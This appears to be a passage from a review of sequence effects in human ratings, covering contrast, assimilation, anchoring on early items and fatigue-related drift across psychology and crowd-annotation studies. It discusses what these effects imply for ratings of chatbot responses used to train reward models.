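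When a rater's severity wanders, the effect of older items can also look larger than it is. In *Serial Dependence Emerges from Optimizing Vision for Noise Robustness*, Higashi, Sugihara and Tanaka (2026) examined data from 83 people who reproduced the angle of striped patterns. Their answers at first appeared to shift more towards the pattern two places back (3.8 degrees) than towards the one just before (2.7 degrees). After the researchers removed the influence of the previous answer, the shift towards the older pattern fell to 2.1 degrees. In a second dataset, it was close to zero.

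### Online reviews

Similar effects appear in online reviews, which offer far more data than experiments. *Decision contamination in the wild* (Vinson, Dale and Jones, 2019) analyzed 2.2 million Yelp reviews of businesses and more than four million Amazon reviews of films and television. For each extra star in a person's previous review, the next rating fell by about 0.16 stars relative to that person's average. The effect shrank steadily for earlier reviews, to 0.03 stars or less for the seventh review back. Vinson and colleagues interpret this as a contrast effect that fades.

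However, the average they used includes the previous rating. For someone with only two reviews, the average is the other rating, so a four-star review counts as three stars above average if the other review gave one star, and as one star below average if it gave five. The calculation itself therefore produces part of the contrast effect. It may also produce part of the fading, because only people with many reviews have a rating from seven reviews earlier, and a single rating has little weight in their averages.

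Vinson and colleagues found no effect when they shuffled the reviews. But the artefact should have survived a shuffle that kept each person's ratings together, so the shuffle probably mixed ratings from different people, in which case it does not rule the artefact out. They also point out that someone who has had a terrible meal may choose the next restaurant more carefully, so the higher rating would reflect a better restaurant.

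*Anchoring Bias in Online Voting* (2012), an earlier study, found the opposite pattern on MovieLens, a site where people rate films from one to five stars. Low ratings tended to follow low ones, and high ratings high ones, more often than in comparison models without anchoring bias. This could be assimilation, but people on MovieLens also choose which films to rate, and someone who rates several favourites in a row would produce the same pattern. Participants in a rating session don't choose what they rate, so neither result is much evidence of what would happen there.

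### Proposed causes

The selective accessibility model, which the psychologist Thomas Mussweiler proposed in 2003, is one explanation for why some studies find assimilation and others find contrast. In this model, people compare each item with the previous one. Their judgment moves towards the previous item if they look for similarities, because they notice what the two share, and away from it if they look for differences. In one experiment, judges' scores for a gymnast shifted towards the previous gymnast's score when the judges believed the two had the same nationality, and away from it when they believed the nationalities differed.

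Kramer, Jones and Sharma (2013), in *Sequential Effects in Judgements of Attractiveness*, found some support for this with faces. The correlation between successive ratings was 0.22 when both faces were the same sex and 0.11 when they were not. But these are plain correlations, so a participant who rates women's faces higher on average than men's would raise the first figure and lower the second without comparing any two faces. Kramer and colleagues still found assimilation when they analysed successive pairs of men's faces and of women's faces separately. They did not report opposite-sex pairs this way, so the size of the difference between same-sex and opposite-sex pairs remains uncertain.

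Chang, Kim and Cho (2017), in *Sequential effects in preference decision*, provide stronger evidence of assimilation because they controlled the order. Sixteen students rated art photographs in pairs. The second photograph in each pair was one that an earlier group had found neutral. Each neutral photograph appeared once after a photograph the earlier group had liked and once after one it had disliked. Its rating was 0.14 standard deviations higher after the liked photograph. Because Chang and colleagues compared each photograph with itself, neither the choice of photographs nor differences in severity between participants can explain the result.

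If the selective accessibility model also holds for chatbot responses, ratings of two answers to the same prompt should tend to assimilate, because the answers are similar. The rating of an answer about tax law that follows a poem should assimilate less or show contrast. None of the studies above tested this with chatbot responses.

Assimilation may also occur because participants start from the previous score and adjust too little. The experiment with alternating faces and ringtones fits this explanation, because the score seems to carry over even when the kind of item changes. Huang and colleagues also found that the pull fell from 0.21 to 0.14 when participants saw each face's average rating after rating it, which gave them another number to start from. The pull was 0.16 when participants spoke their ratings instead of pressing a key. This suggests that some of it came from pressing the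 same key again, though the difference fell just short of significance.

People may also rely more on the previous item when they are unsure about the current one. Higashi and colleagues trained neural networks to remove noise from videos and then showed them striped patterns. Networks trained on clean videos had almost no bias towards the angle of the previous pattern, and the bias grew as the training videos became noisier. They conclude that using the recent past is a sensible way to deal with unclear information. By analogy, assimilation should be strongest for responses that are hard to judge, such as long technical answers outside the participant's expertise.

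Contrast needs a different explanation. Huang and colleagues attribute it to an aftereffect in vision or hearing, partly because it did not carry over between faces and ringtones. They also report that showing the average ratings eliminated contrast, although their analysis still found a small, significant effect. Experiments have also found contrast between written texts, which a visual aftereffect cannot explain. In a 1968 example from Parducci, people judged poisoning a neighbour's barking dog to be more evil after reading about stealing a hotel towel than after reading about using guns on striking workers.

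When people rate text, contrast could arise because they change what they look for. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) had annotators rate how subjective Estonian news articles and web texts were on a scale from 0 to 100. One annotator said in an interview that, after several subjective texts in a row, they might have unconsciously started to look for signs of objectivity, and so rated the following texts as more objective. Gailit and colleagues did not test whether the scores showed this pattern. The comment is one person's impression, but the same thing could easily happen with chatbot responses. For example, someone who has read several wordy answers might start to notice brevity.

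The gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that even a short random sequence must balance out, can produce the same pattern as contrast. A participant who expects about half of the responses to be good may, after three good ones, expect the next to be bad and rate it lower. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue found evidence of this fallacy in the decisions of asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires.

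Contrast should grow with the gap in quality between two items, so an outstanding response should lower the next score more than a good one would. The gambler's fallacy depends instead on the participant's earlier decisions, so a run of "good" labels should make another "good" label less likely, even if each response was only just good enough. The two effects are hard to separate in yes-or-no tasks.

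### Sequence effects in text annotation

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, studied text that crowd workers had annotated in a known order. They predicted each answer from the worker's previous answer and a gold score, which stands for the correct answer:

$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 Y_{t-1} + \beta_2\,\text{Gold}_t + \eta_t$$

If workers judged each item independently, *β*<sub>1</sub> would be zero. A positive value suggests assimilation, and a negative one suggests contrast or the gambler's fallacy. The regression leaves out the quality of the previous item, so *β*<sub>1</sub> combines assimilation toward the previous score with some of the contrast with the previous item's quality.

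Two of the tasks had only two possible answers. Workers decided whether one sentence followed from another in the first task, and which of two events happened first in the second. Experts had supplied the gold answers, and Mathur and colleagues also controlled for how often each worker chose "true". Across all workers, the coefficients were not significant. But some workers gave the same answer to every item, which hides any sequence effect. Without those workers, the coefficients were −0.19 for the first task and −0.51 for the second, both highly significant. Among workers who agreed with the experts at least 60% of the time, they were −0.17 and −0.57.

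These coefficients come from logistic regression, so they describe changes in odds. With a coefficient of −0.57, a worker who would choose an answer 50% of the time after giving the other one would choose it only about 36% of the time after just giving it. This is a large effect, and it occurred among the more accurate workers. Mathur and colleagues cannot tell whether contrast or the gambler's fallacy caused it.

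In a third task, ten workers rated each of 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative it was. The coefficient was −0.03 in the combined data, but it was −0.01 and not significant among workers whose ratings agreed well with the experts'. Workers gave six other ratings between two ratings of the same emotion, which may have weakened any effect.

The fourth task is the closest to a session of chatbot ratings. Workers used a 100-point slider to rate how well English translations of Spanish news sentences captured the meaning of a reference translation. Each set contained 100 items and was rated by at least 15 workers, all in the same order. The items included ten hidden repeats, ten deliberately damaged translations and ten translations by human experts, which Mathur and colleagues used to divide the workers into good, moderate and rejected groups. They then rescaled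 each worker's scores to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, which removed differences in overall severity. The gold score was the average from at least 15 good workers.

This time the coefficients were positive:

| Workers | Whole set | First third | Second third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.030 | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.015 |
| Moderate | 0.037 | 0.063 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
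| Rejected | 0.192 | 0.179 | 0.173 | 0.225 |

For a good worker, a previous score one standard deviation higher raised the next by only 0.03 standard deviations. The effect was about six times as large among rejected workers, some of whom may have moved the slider to roughly the same place each time without reading carefully. Among good and moderate workers, but not rejected ones, the effect fell by about two-thirds or more from the first third to the last third. Mathur and colleagues attribute this decline to workers learning to use the scale.

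Mathur and colleagues also compared translations that followed a low-scoring item with those that followed a high-scoring one. With one worker rating each translation, those after high-scoring items scored 0.18 standard deviations higher. The gap fell to 0.14 when five workers' scores were averaged, 0.13 with ten and 0.12 with fifteen. Averaging removed only a third of the gap because all the workers saw the translations in the same order.

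The regression suggests a smaller effect than this comparison does. If scores follow a bell curve, the averages of the top and bottom thirds differ by about 2.2 standard deviations, so a coefficient of 0.030 predicts a gap of about 0.07. The gold score may explain some of the difference. It averages scores from workers who saw the items in the same order, so it includes any shift they shared, which the regression cannot detect.

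The comparison of high and low predecessors does not control for the quality of the current translation. There were only 12 sets, each with a fixed order, so good translations may have happened to follow other good ones slightly more often. That would have increased the gap, and adding more workers would not have averaged it out.

Either estimate is small for a single pair of responses. If a participant's scores on a 100-point slider have a standard deviation of 20 points, a gap of 0.12 standard deviations is 2.4 points, which could reverse a preference only between responses of nearly equal quality. Mathur and colleagues note that sequence effects should also largely cancel in a translation system's average score when the systems appear in random order.

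The scores of individual translations do not benefit from this cancellation. Mathur and colleagues warn that these scores are therefore a poor basis for training automatic metrics, programs that predict how people would rate a translation. The same concern applies to reward models, which also learn from judgments of individual responses.

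## Anchoring on the first responses rated

Participants score the first response in a session without knowing how it will compare with the rest. If they use the first few responses to work out what each score means, they would give those responses cautious scores near the middle of the scale and judge later responses against the standard the early ones set.

### Rated items and arbitrary numbers

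In psychology, "anchoring" usually refers to a different effect. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the best-known demonstration. Participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group whose number was 10, and 45 in the group whose number was 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

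The number on the wheel pulls estimates towards itself even though it carries no information about the United Nations. The first response in a session is informative, because it is a sample of what the participant is about to rate. It is also a standard of comparison, which should push later scores away from it. Imhoff and Barker (2023), in *Connecting the dots*, found both effects in a series of experiments in which 1,613 people estimated the number of dots in a pattern. Their estimates were lower when a second pattern beside it had more dots. When the comparison was a written number, estimates moved towards it instead, although the pull levelled off for extreme numbers.

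In a rating session, participants can anchor both on the first responses they read and on the numbers they give them. Hiding the slider's number, as PRISM did, helps counter anchoring on numbers, but participants can still compare every later response with the first ones.

### Rating without seeing ahead

Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, propose a model of someone who rates items one by one and judges each only against those already seen. The score of the item at position *t* is

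$$y_t = x(t, r_t) + \varepsilon_t$$

where $r_t$ is the item's rank among the first *t* items, counted from the worst, and $\varepsilon_t$ is random error. The function *x* can take many forms, provided that a higher rank at the same position always earns a higher score. The simplest form they study is

$$x(t, r) = \frac{r}{t + 1}$$

The first item ranks first out of one, so it gets 1/2 whatever its quality. The second gets 1/3 if it is worse than the first and 2/3 if it is better. The tenth item's score can range from 1/11 to 10/11. Scores therefore spread out from the middle as the session goes on. Unlike range-frequency theory, the formula also gives a score for the first item.

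For a rater who wants to report where each item will finally rank but cannot see ahead, the best score for the first item is 1/2. Suppose there are five items in random order, ranked from 1 to 5, with 5 the highest. The first item is equally likely to finish in any rank, so the best guess is 3, which has an average squared error of 2, compared with 6 for a guess of 5. Dividing the guess by *n* + 1, which is 6 here, gives a score of 1/2. If the second item beats the first, its final rank is 4 on average, so its best score is 4/6, or 2/3.

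On average, *t* ranks drawn at random from 1 to *n* are evenly spaced between 0 and *n* + 1. An item that ranks *r* among them has an expected final rank of *r*(*n* + 1)/(*t* + 1), and dividing by *n* + 1 leaves *r*/(*t* + 1), so the rater does not need to know *n*, the length of the session. Wang and Pananjady prove that no other rule has a smaller expected squared error for a rater who considers every order equally likely.

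The rule is sensible for the rater but causes errors when a developer compares responses. In a long session without random error, later responses would get scores close to their true standing, while the first would stay at 1/2. A first response better than 90% of the session would then score below the 40% of responses between it and the middle. Averaged over every quality the first response could have, a quarter of its comparisons with much later responses would be reversed.

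Wang and Pananjady illustrate such a reversal with five items in the order 1, 3, 4, 5, 2, where 1 is the worst and 5 the best:

| Position | True rank | Rank so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 of 1 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 of 2 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 of 3 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 of 4 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 of 5 | 2/6 = 0.33 |

The last item is better than the first but gets a lower score because it follows three strong ones. This formula always puts neighbouring items in the right order, but it can reverse the order of an opening response and a much later one.

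Changing the formula does not remove the problem. Suppose four items, numbered from worst to best, appear in the order 1, 3, 4, 2. The last item is better than the first and ranks second from the bottom, so an item with that rank at position 4 must score higher than the first item's fixed score. In the order 4, 1, 2, 3, the last item is worse than the first and ranks third from the bottom, so an item with that rank must score lower than the same fixed score. These requirements contradict each other because a higher rank should not get a lower score. Any rater who scores only by position and rank so far will therefore reverse some pair in some order of four or more items. A rater with an outside standard of quality can avoid this because their first score does not have to be fixed.

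### The experiments with circles

To test the model, Wang and Pananjady recruited workers on Prolific to judge the sizes of circles that appeared one at a time. Workers placed each circle in one of ten bins, from the smallest 10% of the set to the largest 10%, and the researchers converted the bins to scores from 1 to 10. The workers knew how many circles to expect, earned a bonus for accuracy and could not return to earlier answers.

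In the first experiment, 240 workers rated five circles, with two workers for each of the 120 possible orders. The circles' average scores were closer together when each was rated first than when each was rated last. The two smallest circles received lower scores the later they appeared. The largest received higher scores, though the change was smaller.

The second experiment varied what workers saw first. One group of 25 rated five small circles and then five large ones. Another group of 25 rated the five large circles and then the same five again. In positions six to ten, where both groups saw the same circles, the average score was 8.99 in the first group and 6.78 in the second.

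This gap of 2.2 points is weaker evidence of error than it seems, because workers were asked to rate each circle relative to the set of ten. A worker who knew the whole set would have given the large circles an average of 8 in the first group and 5.5 in the second, where every circle was large. Correct ratings would therefore have differed by 2.5 points. The change in ratings within the second group is clearer evidence of a score shift. Its workers gave the five large circles an average of 7.94 the first time and 6.78 the second, though the correct ratings had not changed.

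A third experiment used the order in the table above. Of the 50 workers who saw it, 40 gave scores that put the first and last circles in the wrong order. Many had forgotten the first circle, so Wang and Pananjady asked everyone at the end which of the two was larger. Of the 25 who remembered correctly, 16 had still scored the circles the wrong way round. For another 50 workers, Wang and Pananjady swapped the first and last circles, so a low score for the last circle was correct. Only one of these workers got the order wrong.

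The 16 workers provide the best evidence that a changing scale, and not just poor memory, can reverse a pair, but with so few people, the true rate could plausibly be from about 45% to 80%. The researchers also chose this order because it should produce a reversal. In the first experiment, which used every order, the raw scores ranked the circles well overall.

### Caution about extreme scores

In *Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments*, Unkelbach and Memmert (2014) attribute the bunching of early scores to judges avoiding the ends of the scale until they know what to expect. A professor who gives the first student an A has no higher grade left for a better one, and a professor who fails the first student must also fail every similar student. Avoiding the extremes helps weak early performances and hurts strong early ones.

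Their evidence includes videos of real university oral exams, which resemble chatbot responses more than circles do because the judges had to assess the quality of answers. Students and professors graded six exams in a row, and the researchers placed the same performances either first or fifth. Good performances received an A 11.5% of the time when graded fifth and never when graded first. Poor ones received an F 30.6% of the time when graded fifth and 22.4% when graded first. Both the students and the professors, who gave these exams in real life, showed the effect.

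Another experiment tested whether merely expecting more items affects ratings. Judges watched one gymnastics performance and rated it bad, average or good. Of those who expected to judge only that performance, 57.2% chose "bad" or "good", compared with 25% of those who expected to judge eight. Neither group had seen an earlier performance, so earlier items can't explain the difference.

The two explanations differ on whether the length of a session affects the first rating. Unkelbach and Memmert expect people to rate the first item more cautiously in a longer series, because a longer series is more likely to contain something better or worse. Wang and Pananjady's formula gives the first item a score of 1/2 in a session of any length. If Unkelbach and Memmert are right, a participant who expects 60 responses will give the first one a more moderate score than one who expects five. Researchers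 could test this by changing only the announced number of responses.

### How long the first items matter

An early score near the middle affects only the early responses. Anchoring would be more serious if the first few responses also set the scale for everything that follows, but under the *r*/(*t* + 1) formula they do so only briefly. If five opening responses that are all worse than a later one are replaced by five that are all better, the later response's rank falls by five places. This lowers its score by 0.45 at position 10 but only 0.12 at position 40.

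In *Adjustment to a Shifted Set of Stimuli*, the psychologist Haubensak reports a longer-lasting effect. He asked people to rate the size of squares from 1 to 6. One group first rated only the eight smallest of 16 squares, and another rated only the eight largest, for 64 trials each. Both groups then rated the full set. After 128 more trials, the squares the two groups placed in the middle of the scale still differed by 1.6 steps in the series of 16.

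He concludes that people store early pairs of item and score in memory and use them as standards. But the early squares could matter just because they remain part of the context. If participants gave equal weight to every square they had seen, range-frequency theory, with its usual equal weighting of range and frequency, would predict a gap of about 2.2 steps at the end. The observed gap is smaller, so these results can be explained without any special influence of the first items. Sixty-four trials is also far more than the first few responses of a session.

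Haubensak's next experiment suggests that people can largely discard an early scale if they want to. Before the full set appeared, he told some participants to form an entirely new scale, and he reminded them on every trial. The two groups then ended up with nearly the same scale, although the experiment was too small to rule out a difference of less than half a step. Participants he told to keep their old scale mostly did. Chatbot raters seldom receive either instruction, and Haubensak found that people left to choose tend to compromise.

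Haubensak's consistency model also challenges the earlier explanation of how the mix of responses affects ratings. *Category Ratings of Visual Velocity Support Haubensak's Consistency Model* (Ehrenstein and Sokolov, 1996), a study of speed judgments, contrasts the model with the idea that people try to use each score equally often. In the consistency model, people try to give similar items the same score each time, and the early items matter most. If most of a session's responses are weak, the first few probably are too. The participant spreads the scale over them, so an average response that comes later gets a high score. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the mix also affected the ratings of Mellers and Birnbaum's dot patterns, where participants could see the full range before they began.

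The most relevant evidence from text comes from judgments of search results. *Anchoring and Adjustment in Relevance Estimation* (Shokouhi, White and Yilmaz, 2015) describes an earlier study by Scholer and colleagues in which people judged how relevant documents were to a search. People gave lower ratings later if they had started with many highly relevant documents, and higher ratings if they had started with poor ones. This is what we would expect if people used the early documents as standards.

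Shokouhi and colleagues studied the immediately preceding document instead. Assessors were more likely to label a document "Good" if they had labelled the previous one "Good". They argue that the results are compatible, since one document hardly changes what a person expects of the whole set, whereas a run of documents can. However, they grouped the documents by the label assessors had given the preceding one, so differences in severity between assessors could have produced some of the similarity between consecutive labels.

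### What participants know before the first item

In the circle experiments, workers gave larger circles higher average scores even when rating them first. If the workers had truly begun without a scale, the average first score would not have depended on size. In the second experiment, the *r*/(*t* + 1) formula predicts an average of 5.5 for the first five large circles, but workers gave them an average of 7.94. They evidently knew that the circles were large, even though Wang and Pananjady had told them not to hold prior beliefs about size.

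Wang and Pananjady suspect that their instructions were partly responsible, because they included some shapes that workers may have used as anchor points. Workers may also have assumed that no circle would be larger than the screen. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because every worker saw the instructions and had a screen.

Wang and Pananjady model a rater's prior knowledge as a number of items, $n_0$, that the rater has already seen. The rater compares the first real item with these, and the denominator of the $t$-th item's score becomes $n_0 + t + 1$. If a participant has five earlier responses in mind and finds the first response in the session better than four of them, it ranks fifth from the bottom of six and scores 5/7, or 0.71, instead of the 0.50 it would get without them. When they tried to correct the scores from their first experiment, assuming that workers had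 no prior knowledge, they overcorrected.

Guidelines for rating chatbot responses often contain examples, which can have the same effect as the shapes. An ordinary first response will look good if all the examples are poor, and weak if the only example is excellent. If an example is printed with its score, that number may also pull ratings towards it. Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, found that an irrelevant number influenced people's estimates more when it came before the background information than when it came after. They report a moderate effect of 0.52 standard deviations, but their averages and spreads imply about 0.8, so the size is uncertain. Examples chosen to represent the whole range can be useful, as with deliberate warm-up items, but examples picked only to explain the task may set the scale by accident.

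The circle experiments probably exaggerate how much chatbot ratings depend on comparisons between responses. Wang and Pananjady told workers to rate each circle by its place in the set, whereas a chatbot rating guideline may define the top score as "correct and complete", which a first response can earn without being compared to others. Circles also differ only in size, while responses can differ in accuracy, tone and moral acceptability. Unkelbach and Memmert don't expect raters to be cautious early on when the right judgment is obvious, as when a student answers every question quickly and precisely. On that view, a first response with a plain factual error should still get a low score, and the opening scores for style and tone should be the least reliable.

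## Fatigue and drift over a long session

By the fortieth response, a participant has usually settled on what each score means, but their scoring can still change. They may get tired or bored, and may also get better at the task. Fatigue and practice can both lower scores, so researchers cannot tell from a change in the average which one has occurred.

### Five kinds of drift

The participant in the earlier example would give response A 62 points out of 100 and response B 55 if context had no effect. Drift can affect this pair of ratings in five ways.

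A participant's severity can drift, meaning they gradually become harsher or more lenient. If they become 10 points harsher over 60 responses, comparisons between neighbouring responses are barely affected. But if response A is 7 points better than response B, and B comes first and A last, B would score 3 points higher than A.

**Spread.** The participant's scores move closer to their average. Responses rated at the same stage keep their order, with smaller gaps between them, but responses rated at different stages can swap places. Suppose the average is 50 and the spread has halved by the end of the session. A late response worth 62 then gets 56 and ranks below an early one worth 58. Late responses worth less than the average get scores that are too high.

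**Noise.** The participant's scores become less consistent. If the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 5 points, B scores higher than A in 16% of pairs. If the standard deviation is 10 points, this rises to 31%. This error isn't biased toward either response, so a reward model trained on many such pairs would still rank A higher, but the gap in reward would fall from 1.65 to 0.80.

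Fatigue can lead a participant to stop telling responses apart and repeat the same score. On a five-point scale this produces ties, so the main problem is lost data. On a 100-point slider, a participant who leaves the handle in roughly the same place might give 70, 72 and 71, and those accidental differences become preference pairs.

With practice, the participant learns the guidelines and makes fewer mistakes. *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (Henley and Piorkowski, 2024) reports that annotators looked up the labelling rules most at the start of a task. Pairs from late in the session may therefore be the most reliable. But a participant who has just learned to check citations will mark down a late response for a fault they missed in an early one. From the scores alone, the participant would appear to have become harsher.

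### A decline over fifty tweets

Survey research gives some reason to expect the quality of scores to decline over a long session. As a questionnaire gets longer, respondents are more likely to satisfice, which means picking an answer that is good enough without weighing all the options. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) cites this finding and looks for a similar change in annotators. It uses data from 908 people on Prolific, who each judged whether the tweets in a batch of 50 contained hate speech or offensive language. The researchers randomly assigned 3,000 tweets to batches and randomized the order within each batch.

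The last tweet in a batch was 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labeled "hate speech" and 4.5 percentage points less likely to be labeled "offensive language". If annotators apply a label whenever a tweet's severity passes some threshold, and severity follows a bell curve, the threshold rose by about 0.1 standard deviations. On a 100-point slider with a standard deviation of 20, that shift would be about 2 points, too small to reverse the order of the pair scored 62 and 55.

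Beck and colleagues suggest that fatigue or boredom may be the main cause but warn that their data cannot test this. All 15 annotators of a batch saw the tweets in the same order, which makes it hard to separate fatigue from learning, contrast or assimilation. Annotators may also have got used to coarse language, which would make them more lenient without making them careless. Beck and colleagues add that if the randomization failed, which is possible, the later tweets may simply have been milder.

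The shared order also makes the decline less certain than it looks. The published standard errors are the size one gets by treating all 44,550 labels as independent. But only 60 different tweets appeared at each position, each labeled about 15 times, so if the early tweets happened to be more offensive, all those repeated labels would reflect it. If half of the variation in labels came from differences between tweets, the standard errors should be about 2.8 times as large. The decline in hate speech labels would then no longer be significant, and the decline in offensive language labels would be borderline.

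The same dataset allows a comparison that avoids this problem, because Beck and colleagues used several versions of the task with the same tweets in the same order. In two versions, annotators answered both questions about a tweet before moving on to the next tweet. In two others, they went through the whole batch with one question and then went through it again with the other. The table shows the average share of tweets that received each label, as implied by the regression estimates:

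| Label | Procedure | When this question came first | When it came second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Both questions tweet by tweet | 29.6% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech | One question per pass | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| Offensive language | Both questions tweet by tweet | 58.5% | 58.8% |
| Offensive language | One question per pass | 58.8% | 54.4% |

The share of tweets labelled offensive was 4.4 points lower among annotators who had already gone through the batch once. Question order alone probably doesn't explain the drop, because it made almost no difference to this label when annotators finished each tweet before starting the next. Chance differences between tweets can't explain it either. This supports an effect of time on task, but annotators on their second pass had also read every tweet before, and a familiar insult may seem less offensive. For hate speech, the drop was 1.4 points whether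 annotators finished each tweet before the next or went through the batch twice, so the long first pass doesn't seem to have lowered the share further.

### Falling agreement over several weeks

The rate at which annotators assign a label shows only changes in severity. Agreement between annotators and the length of label runs can reveal other kinds of drift. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) measured both. Three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language. After a training round, they worked through seven batches of 500 between mid-March and late May, so the results describe drift across many sessions rather than within one.

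Kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. More than half of the fall came between the fourth and fifth batches. Runs of identical labels also became longer, averaging 1.4 to 1.5 labels in training and 1.7 to 1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was clearest in two of the three annotators. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the longer runs as a sign of labelling on autopilot.

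The run lengths are weak evidence of autopilot, because careful annotators also produce runs. In the final dataset, 15% of the tweets are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. If these tweets came in random order, correct labels would form runs of 1.6 tweets on average. The late runs are only slightly longer, and a less even mix of tweets in the later batches could also have lengthened them. Comparing each annotator's runs with those in a shuffled copy of the same labels would help separate the effect of autopilot from that of the mix.

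Labelling speed was a poor warning sign of falling agreement. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. But the largest speed-up came between the first two batches, when agreement was still high, and agreement fell most after the annotators' speed had levelled off. Annotators also spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they disagreed on.

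Agreement among the three students depended most on how close together in time they labelled a tweet. It was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that annotators working at the same time have similar energy and judge borderline cases similarly. They link the growing delays to coursework and exams. Students who labelled a tweet in the same minute may also have been sitting together and talking, although the researchers describe their labels as independent.

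These results can't distinguish the effects of fatigue from those of a busy timetable. With only three annotators, a change in how one of them labels tweets affects two of the three pairwise comparisons used to calculate the agreement score. The score also wouldn't reveal any drift that all three shared, such as a growing tendency to label tweets neutral.

### How individuals change

A group average can stay level while some participants get worse and others improve. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) examines individual changes in CIFAR-10H, a public record of 2,571 crowd workers who each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories, such as cat and truck. The photographs have correct answers, so the records directly show changes in each worker's accuracy.

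Workers were right 94.9% of the time on average. Only 18 of them, or 0.7%, lost more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of the session. Mou and colleagues describe three of these workers in detail:

- One was nearly perfect for about 120 photographs and then became much less accurate.
- Another fell to about 15% accuracy for a short stretch in the middle and then recovered fully.
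- A third improved at first, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and then partly recovered.

Nine of the 18 had passed the attention checks, which are easy questions meant to catch careless workers. The session had ten checks, about one for every 20 photographs, so a short lapse could easily fall between them.

The 18 workers' records are useful as evidence of how varied drift can be, but they don't show that people get worse on average. Mou and colleagues looked for declines and do not report how many workers improved by as much. With 100 photographs in each half, a few large drops would also happen by chance. In a rating session, the worker whose performance collapsed late would produce mostly noise at the end. The worker who lapsed briefly would produce a patch of bad scores in the middle, which a comparison of the first and last few responses would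 miss.

### Evidence that ratings stay stable

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016), the largest study of crowd workers over time, found almost no decline in accuracy. It analysed several million image annotations made by Amazon Mechanical Turk workers over three to nine months, focusing on workers who had completed at least 100 tasks or at least five hours of work. Accuracy fell from 97.9% at the start to 96.6% at the end for image descriptions, and from 88.4% to 87.5% for written questions and answers. It rose from 88.1% to 89.0% for checking other workers' answers.

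These workers also became faster, going from 4.5 seconds per check at first to under 3.4 seconds later. Their accuracy did not fall, which suggests practice rather than carelessness. Only about 7% of the workers who described images and 2% of those who wrote questions satisficed, for example by writing the same generic phrases for almost every image.

Hata and colleagues then tested whether workers were doing only enough to get paid. They randomly assigned 1,134 workers to tasks that required either 96% or 70% accuracy on attention checks. The requirement had no significant effect on accuracy, but it did affect who stayed. Among workers who needed 96% and could see their rating, 200 of 267 stopped after falling below that level.

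Hata and colleagues suggest that workers take a break or quit when they feel tired. A participant who must rate all 60 responses to get paid has more reason to keep going, so the study is limited evidence about rating sessions. The study also followed each worker from their first task to their last, often over weeks. If workers got worse during every sitting and recovered overnight, the decline would barely show. The accuracy measure could also have hidden a shift in severity, because a check counted as correct when it matched the majority of three workers, and all three could have become more lenient.

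In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), two annotators read 1,000 sentences containing "rather than" from research papers on language processing and marked whether each use annoyed them. Annoyance has no correct answer, so this task resembles rating the style of a chatbot response more closely than sorting photographs does. The researchers included 80 hidden repeats per annotator.

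One annotator gave 76% of the repeats the same label as the first time, and the other did so for 84%. Few of the changes involved "annoying". The first annotator switched to that label three times and away from it four times, and the second switched to it twice and never away. The labels were noisy but did not move clearly in one direction. In preference data, this much noise would probably do more harm than the drift.

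Both annotators found a larger share of sentences annoying in later labelling. They labelled the first two batches on different days, and the second annotator's rate for sentences from 2026 papers rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second but stayed flat within each batch. The first annotator's rate was the same in both batches but rose from 11.5% to 17.9% in a later set of sentences, and this annotator also reported becoming more sensitive to the construction. This kind of change is closer to practice than to fatigue, since people notice more of what they have been looking for.

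This is limited evidence against drift. Both annotators were authors of the study and expected the 2026 sentences to annoy them more. They also marked less than a tenth of all sentences as "annoying", so the 80 repeats probably included only five to seven they had first marked that way. With so few, the study could have missed even a fairly large shift.

### When the responses are long

Most of these studies used items that take a few seconds to judge, but a chatbot response can take several minutes. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people each read 60 pairs of 450-word stories and rated them on six qualities. Each person read about 54,000 words, which takes more than five hours at the median of 5.2 minutes per pair. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), annotators took an average of 35 minutes to label 20 quotations, longer than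 the 20 to 30 minutes the researchers had recommended.

At the speeds in these studies, 50 items would take anywhere from a few minutes to half a day:

| Item | Study | Time per item | Time for 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking an answer about an image | Hata and colleagues | 3.4 to 4.5 seconds | 3 to 4 minutes |
| Sentiment of a tweet | Abdulmumin and colleagues | 9 to 20 seconds | 8 to 17 minutes |
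| Label for a quotation | *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* | 1.75 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| Pair of short stories | *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* | 5.2 minutes | 4.3 hours |

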